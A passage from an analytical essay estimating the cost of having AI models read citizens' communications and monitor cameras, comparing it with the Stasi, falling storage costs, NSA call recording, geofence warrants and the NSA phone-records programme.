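| Cameras, 1,000 tokens every second | 100 billion | 1.4 million | 3,900 to 5,400 | 33% |

There are clearly enough chips to read the text. Transcribing the speech first would take more of them, around 43,000 if each transcribed 465 hours of speech an hour, the slowest speed that fits a $1 billion budget. Monitoring cameras would take a modest data centre if the frames were small and infrequent, but a third of the racks Nvidia had sold if they were large and captured every second.

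The supply of chips is growing fast enough to change this within a few years. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run a fixed model grows by a factor of 3.4 a year. If that continues, the workload that now takes a third of capacity would take about a tenth after one year and 3% after two. Demand is growing even faster, by a factor of about 10 a year on the available evidence, so Epoch AI expects a shortage in which large models become more expensive and everyday users move to smaller ones. Routine monitoring would be affected less than most uses because it can use small models and wait for idle chips.

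The 1,900 racks contain about 26 petabytes of high-bandwidth memory, which is in short supply in 2026. Reading, unlike writing, makes little use of that memory's speed. When a chip is waiting for data from memory while writing one customer's answer, providers already have it read text for another. A government that could use this waiting time might read a great deal without buying many chips, although this works best if the monitor uses the same model as the provider's customers.

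A government can also require suppliers to fill its orders first. In the US, the Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, allows this. A chip shortage can therefore delay the most ambitious camera system by a few years, but it is not really a separate limit from the price of inference, because scarcity raises the price and a buyer who can pay more or claim priority still gets chips.

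### What happened when earlier costs fell

East Germany shows that a government that wants control badly enough may spend heavily on surveillance even when it is expensive. By 1989 its secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff and 189,000 informers in a population of about 16 million. The same proportions in the United States would require about 1.9 million full-time staff and 3.9 million informers.

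The Stasi's surveillance helped suppress organised opposition for decades, but it did not save the government in 1989. Its informers sat in people's kitchens and heard what they said, which a language model cannot do, so cheap inference replaces the officers who read reports more easily than the informers who supply them.

AI monitoring reduces the number of people who have to cooperate. The Windows on Theory essay points out that human officials can leak, blow the whistle or refuse an illegal order, and that a model working on one small task may not know enough to recognise an abuse. Dwarkesh gives the example of the East German border guards who declined to shoot when crowds came to the Berlin Wall. The public learned of the NSA's phone-records programme because Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked documents about it. If models did most of the monitoring, fewer people would be able to refuse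 orders or leak.

The falling cost of storage is a closer comparison. In *Recording Everything* (2011), the engineer John Villasenor forecast that authoritarian governments would soon be able to afford to store nearly everything their citizens said or did. He estimated that a person's phone calls took up 3.3 gigabytes a year, which cost 17 cents to store in 2011 and would cost about 2 cents by 2015.

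Storage prices fell more slowly than he expected. Hard disks still cost around 1.5 cents per gigabyte in the early 2020s, so storing a year of one person's calls cost about 5 cents. The error hardly mattered, because even at 17 cents per person, storing every American's calls would have cost less than $60 million a year. Inference prices could likewise fall more slowly than forecast and still leave reading text affordable.

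*The Washington Post* reported in 2014 that the NSA had built a system that could record all of a foreign country's phone calls and keep them for 30 days. Analysts listened to less than 1% of them. This is strong evidence that labour, not storage, had become the limit on listening. It also suggests that the agency would have processed far more of the calls if inference had been free, since it already had the recordings and faced few legal restrictions on spying abroad.

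Tracking people's movements became cheap at about the same time. Bankston and Soltani compared the costs in 2014 and proposed a rule of thumb that courts have not adopted: a new technique violates a reasonable expectation of privacy if it makes surveillance ten times cheaper. Having a model read conversations would easily meet that threshold, since it is roughly 10,000 times cheaper than paying people to read them.

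Police use of geofence warrants, which cover every device near a certain place at a certain time, grew quickly while the data was easy to get. Google received 982 of these warrants in 2018 and 11,554 in 2020. The data helped solve some crimes, but it also included people who merely happened to be nearby. In late 2023, Google announced that it would keep users' location history on their own devices, which would leave it with little to hand over. This change in storage did more to restrict such searches than a higher cost probably would have.

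The NSA's phone-records programme is the best-documented case of monitoring that was affordable but not very useful. After 2001, the agency collected bulk records of who called whom from American phone companies, with a secret court's approval. As Dwarkesh describes it, the agency argued that every record was legally "relevant" because some might help a future investigation. In 2014, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. The programme arguably helped identify only one unknown suspect, in the case of the $8,500 donation to a Somali group.

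Congress replaced the programme in 2015 with a narrower one, in which phone companies kept the records and the NSA requested those connected to particular targets. A later report by the same watchdog put the cost of the new programme at about $100 million from 2015 to 2019. In that time it twice provided the FBI with new information, which in one case led to a new investigation. The NSA stopped using the programme in 2019, after finding that phone companies had sent it records it had no authority to collect.

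So the agency had spent years paying for a phone records program that produced very little, probably because the cost was small next to its budget and nobody wanted to be responsible for missing an attack. A government could easily make the same choice about having a model read messages. The program's poor results are weaker evidence about how useful that reading would be, because the records contained numbers, times and durations but not what anyone said.
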